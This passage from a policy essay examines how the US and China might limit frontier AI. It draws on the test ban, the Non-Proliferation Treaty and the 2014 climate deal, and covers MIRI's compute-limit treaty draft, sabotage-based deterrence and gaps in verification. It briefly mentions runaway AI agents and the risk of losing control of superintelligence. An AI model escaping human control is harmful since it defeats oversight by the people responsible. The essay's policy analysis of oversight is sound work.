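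Pax Silica partly resembles the bargain Forethought recommends, but the middle powers have not obtained the most important part. The San Francisco Declaration mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" without promising access to a particular model. It also does not require American companies to test their models or tell partners about accidents. Countries that supply essential components could reasonably ask for both, especially while the details are still open.

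One of the proposed working groups would cover AI security and resilience. Japan and South Korea could use it to ask the United States for prompt warnings about serious accidents and for a chance to test new models before release. The United States would give up little by agreeing, and neither country would have to threaten an ally. The United States is already discussing accident warnings with China, so it would struggle to justify telling its own partners less.

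## How major powers come to accept limits

No coalition of smaller countries is about to force limits on American and Chinese AI developers, so much depends on what the two governments will accept voluntarily. Major powers have sometimes limited dangerous activities they valued. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and a few years later they agreed not to spread them. In 2014 the United States and China announced limits on their greenhouse gas emissions.

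### The 1963 test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. A month after the explosion, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed that the powers suspend testing while they negotiated. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

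Fallout reached the testing countries too. Rain brought down strontium-90, which the body absorbs like calcium, so it passed from grass into milk and from milk into children's bones. Volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth for scientists to measure. Teeth from children born in 1963 contained about 50 times as much strontium-90 as teeth from children born in 1950.

Public alarm helped bring the powers into negotiations in 1958, and they suspended their tests, but the talks stalled and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The main dispute was about underground tests. A bomb exploded in the air leaves debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away, which is how the United States discovered the first Soviet test in 1949. A small underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and scientists using the instruments of the time often couldn't tell the two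 apart. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three at most.

They could avoid the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The United States and Britain had offered this in August 1962, and the Soviet Union had refused. Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also falling out with China, and both superpowers had just finished large series of tests, so they had less to lose by stopping. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Because of that condition, he risked little if the Soviets ignored the offer. Ten days later the two governments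 agreed to set up a hotline. In July American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the treaty in ten days.

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and it did so by 80 votes to 19. To win over his generals, he promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. The two superpowers conducted about two-thirds of their nuclear tests after signing, so the treaty did far more to reduce radioactive fallout in children's teeth than to advance disarmament. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

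People outside the superpowers made nuclear testing unpopular years before either government was ready to stop. Eight non-aligned countries also drafted a compromise on inspections in 1962. These outsiders could not have created the fear that followed the Cuban missile crisis, but without their work the leaders might not have had a nearly finished treaty to take up.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

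Ireland had no nuclear weapons and belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed at the United Nations that states with nuclear weapons should not give them to others, and that other states should not acquire them. He withdrew the proposal for lack of support and returned with new versions. The Soviet Union abstained on one in 1959 and the United States on another in 1960. In December 1961 the General Assembly adopted his resolution unanimously.

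The superpowers then did little about it for several years. The United States was planning a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several member countries, and the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed West Germans a share in such weapons. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made stopping the spread of the bomb look more urgent. Kennedy had already warned that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s. The United States dropped the fleet plan, and in August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts of a nonproliferation treaty.

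They agreed more easily because most of the burden fell on other countries. In return for renouncing nuclear weapons, those countries asked for and got a right to civilian nuclear technology, a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and a conference every five years to review progress. They also limited the treaty to 25 years, after which its members would decide how long to extend it.

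The Non-Proliferation Treaty's original time limit gave the non-nuclear states a second chance to bargain. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised to complete a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but the United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Because the extension was indefinite, the non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire.

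Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. The promise of disarmament achieved much less, and the superpowers' arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. Ireland proposed a workable idea before the powers wanted it. Other countries, including Mexico and Sweden, then used the powers' need for signatures to improve the terms.

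### The climate announcement of 2014

For years American senators refused to limit emissions unless China did, and Chinese officials answered that rich countries had caused the problem. On 12 November 2014 in Beijing, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China would stop the growth of its carbon dioxide emissions by around 2030 and get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Together, the two countries released over 40% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

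Both leaders had domestic reasons to agree. In January 2013 smog in Beijing exceeded the top of the scale the American embassy used for its hourly readings, and in 2014 China's premier declared war on pollution. China also made most of the world's solar panels, partly because of German demand. Obama had proposed limits on power station emissions in June 2014, so he already had a proposal for helping to meet his target. Officials negotiated in private for months, so neither side had to bargain in front of its critics.

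The announcement deprived other governments of a good excuse for waiting, and a year later nearly all of them adopted the Paris Agreement. Its negotiators knew that the US Senate would reject binding targets, so they made them non-binding. In the final hours, the Americans had a "shall" changed to "should" in a sentence about rich countries' emissions cuts. This let Obama join without Senate approval, but it also meant a later president could withdraw the same way. Donald Trump took the United States out in November 2020, Joe Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump left again in January 2026. In 2024 American emissions were roughly a fifth below their 2005 level, short of the target for 2025.

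China did not follow the United States out of the Paris Agreement, and its emissions have recently been flat or falling. China benefits from cleaner air and from selling solar panels and electric cars, whoever is US president.

### Conditions for a limit

The table compares the three agreements with the situation of frontier AI in late 2026.

| | Test ban | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2014 climate targets | Frontier AI |
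|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the powers gained | Less fallout, lower tension | Fewer nuclear rivals | Cleaner air, new industries, less warming | Fewer accidents and attacks |
| Who had to agree first | Three governments | Two governments | Two governments | Two governments with power over perhaps a dozen companies |
| How others could check | From afar | Inspections of civilian sites | Energy statistics, satellites | Large data centres from afar, little else |
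| Support in the United States | Senate vote of 80 to 19 | Senate vote of 83 to 15 | President only | Growing alarm, but a president hostile to regulation |

All three attempts succeeded, so they cannot show that each condition is necessary, and it helps to compare them with a treaty that lacked verification. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries to act. He gave up little, because he thought such weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear ones. In 1972 the superpowers signed a ban that provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Mutual interest and few deciders can therefore be enough to get a treaty signed, but they can't ensure that a power complies when nobody can check.

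Verification also affected what the powers agreed to limit. They banned only the nuclear tests they could detect. Support at home mattered most for how long a limit lasted, since one election was enough to end American participation in the Paris Agreement.

### From the incident channel to Shenzhen

Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue it and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

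The channel addresses a real danger. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that if runaway AI agents entered Chinese power stations or American military networks, neither government could easily convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. An investor told the newspaper that the channel's usefulness depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end, but the published texts don't specify either.

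Trump ruled out a slowdown the day after the agreement. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign ministry was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

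The two presidents met again on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Trump told the leaders there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi urged him to work with China to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

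The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control, so the agreement Bessent described extends an older promise. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Requiring a commander to approve each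 strike would be much stricter than requiring one signature at the start of a campaign.

Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Officials scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's *United Daily News*, but by early December there was no public sign of its results.

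A government can oppose global rules and still want guardrails with China. The superpowers settled the main points of the 1963 and 1967 treaties between themselves before inviting other countries to sign. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to talk, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. The same lead could make China reluctant to agree, because a limit that froze both countries at their current levels would leave China permanently behind.

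### Where their interests already overlap

The United States and China would give up less by limiting other people's access to dangerous AI than by limiting themselves. Both have reason to keep criminals and hostile groups from obtaining systems that can break into networks. Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools with that ability, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring the two countries together.

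The test ban suggests that major powers need more than a shared fear to accept limits. The superpowers both feared fallout for years before they signed, and they still disagreed over inspections. A rule against spreading dangerous AI would also leave a gap, because the major powers' own laboratories could still cause an accident, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the nuclear powers with their bombs.

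If the powers needed other countries' cooperation, those countries could demand terms in return, such as access to safe systems, independent testing of American and Chinese models, and a date when the agreement would lapse unless they renewed it. The history of the disarmament promise suggests asking for specific duties with deadlines, because good faith is hard to enforce. The leaders who signed the call by Norway and Finland could prepare such terms before the powers want them, as Aiken did.

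Competition over chips makes limits harder to agree on. The American rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips abroad came only days before the Shenzhen meeting, and on 4 December China's foreign ministry warned against a "technological iron curtain", Gulf News reports. The governments that negotiated with the Soviet Union in 1963 were not trying to cut off its supply of uranium.

### The White House accord

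Before it can promise China restraint, the US government needs some control over its own companies. The superpowers carried out their nuclear tests themselves, but private companies build American frontier AI. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of oversight, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains:

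1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the findings and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

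The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It creates no official auditor or common testing method, so a company can choose a lenient evaluator and still claim to comply. It also sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

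ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". Even without an accord, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their work after accidents that summer. But Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise under competitive pressure, and the new promise would face the same pressure.

The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which the text allows to be made law later. If Congress passed such a law, American officials would have something to offer in talks with China. The political mood could help. KJZZ reports that Trump replaced the White House's cyber director after a growing number of technical outages, and that in the midterm elections voters of both parties opposed unlimited building of data centres. But Trump has since continued to urge towns to accept them.

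### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

MIRI has drafted the most detailed plan for a treaty, and the proposed coalition against superintelligence would borrow its inspections from that draft. Under the draft, the United States and China would each bring in their allies. Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed in 2022. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Existing models could stay in use. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, into monitored data centres.

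The limits on training and on chips support each other. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, while 100,000 would need seven hours. Anyone who cheated would therefore have to train very slowly on a small unregistered cluster or use a large one, which would be easier to find.

Better methods would undermine this arrangement by letting developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable in general or make training harder to monitor. Inspectors would track and regularly interview the relatively few people able to do such research.

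The main objection to such an agreement is that the political will for it does not exist, as MIRI admits. The test ban let the superpowers continue their weapons programmes by testing underground, but MIRI wants the United States and China to stop advancing a technology that both consider decisive for their wealth and security. They would have to stop before anyone can prove where the danger begins. Banning research would also require a degree of surveillance that many scientists would resist.

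Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that leaders could accept intrusive checks if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he points to the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, for example, American inspectors lived for years outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah. But by then the superpowers had been negotiating about nuclear weapons for three decades.

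### Restraint through threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival powers can restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. In their view, a major power that saw another approaching superintelligence would fear both its rival's victory and a loss of control, so it would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It could start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and in the extreme case bomb the data centre. If every power expects this, none gains by rushing ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

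To make the threat less likely to start a war by accident, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities. They also claim that this situation largely exists already, because data centres are hard to defend.

The main objection is that a government would have to know when to strike. A nuclear power can see that missiles have landed, but it may not be able to tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 projects are close to superintelligence, and spies raise the alarm for 90% of these dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones. There would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so if a government attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects. A government that waited for better evidence might strike too late.

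Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more than before. Governments have hesitated to go further against stronger states. In July 1963 Kennedy had his negotiator in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and China tested its bomb the next year.

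The threat might still add a little caution, and a verified agreement would need some penalty for breaking it. Barnett accepts that force might be necessary in an extreme case. The proposals differ over whether governments first agree on what is forbidden and how to check. Agreeing on this first would make false alarms and surprises less likely. According to VOA, Wang published an essay on 22 November warning that people may be unable to keep control of superintelligence, and he called on researchers to leave the "default path".

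### What inspectors could check today

The table draws mainly on Barnett's assessment of what governments could verify.

| What a rival would want to know | Could it check today? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Mostly, with satellites and power records | Military sites |
| Where new AI chips go | Probably, because few factories make them | Smuggling after the sale |
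| Whether a data centre has been switched off | Yes, with inspectors on site | It also stops harmless uses |
| What running chips are doing | Only with intrusive access | Monitoring devices that could withstand a state do not exist yet |
| Whether small clusters exist | Barely | They look like ordinary computers |
| Whether secret research goes on | Partly, by tracking leading researchers | Classified programmes |
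| Whether a trained model has been deleted | No | Copying is easy |

Size matters so much because a small group of chips uses too little electricity for satellites to find it. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. Sixteen need about 22 kilowatts, as much as ten electric kettles.

Inspectors can also miss larger violations when they look only where a government lets them. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at the same complex as declared sites that the International Atomic Energy Agency was regularly inspecting. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the agency drew up stronger rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept the rules. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors similar rights from the start, including some access to military data centres, which would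 probably be the hardest point to negotiate.

The two powers could reach an agreement before everything in the table is possible. Following the example of the 1963 treaty, they could begin by limiting what they can already see, such as the size of training runs in known data centres. Unlike that treaty, which left out only underground tests, such a limit could leave out the most dangerous work.

Other countries could help monitor compliance. The Netherlands knows who buys its chip-making machines, and Taiwan knows who buys its chips. Neutral experts could develop the monitoring devices, so that neither power suspects the other of rigging them. Swedish seismologists did similar work for the nuclear talks, spending decades on ways to detect underground tests.

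### Why the option is shrinking

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would therefore have to watch every small cluster instead of a few large ones. The leading models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive, so no agreement can recall a dangerous model after developers publish it or thieves steal it.

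Improving methods have a similar effect. Barnett cites estimates that the calculations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needed 10²⁷ calculations today, a thousand times MIRI's limit, it would fit under the limit in a little over six years at the slow rate and in about 20 months at the fast one. AI systems that can do AI research would shorten the time further and make tracking human researchers pointless.

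Chips are also spreading. In December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China, Gulf News reports. American controls on chips may help the United States keep its lead, but they give China a reason to make its own chips. Alibaba is training its next model on chips it designed, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Barnett favours controls on chip-making machines to keep the supply chain concentrated, so that inspectors can follow new chips. Restricting sales of the chips themselves could undermine this by speeding up the growth of a second supply chain that the United States can't monitor.

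The political obstacles may grow too. As companies, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI, they will think they have more to lose from stopping its progress, and AI companies will have more money to lobby against a halt.

Barnett concedes that nobody knows how close any of these developments is to making restraint impossible, and the wide range of his estimates for progress shows how little researchers can measure. The most capable systems may also keep needing enormous data centres, so governments could still limit those systems even after older abilities had spread. But several of the changes are almost impossible to reverse, so a government that waits for proof risks getting it too late to act.

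Barnett therefore recommends measures that involve little sacrifice now. Governments would record where chips are, require new ones to report their location, pay for research on monitoring and make developers report dangerous abilities. The United States and China could also start exchanging information about their main data centres and what their newest systems can do through their existing dialogue, and neither would have to slow down first.
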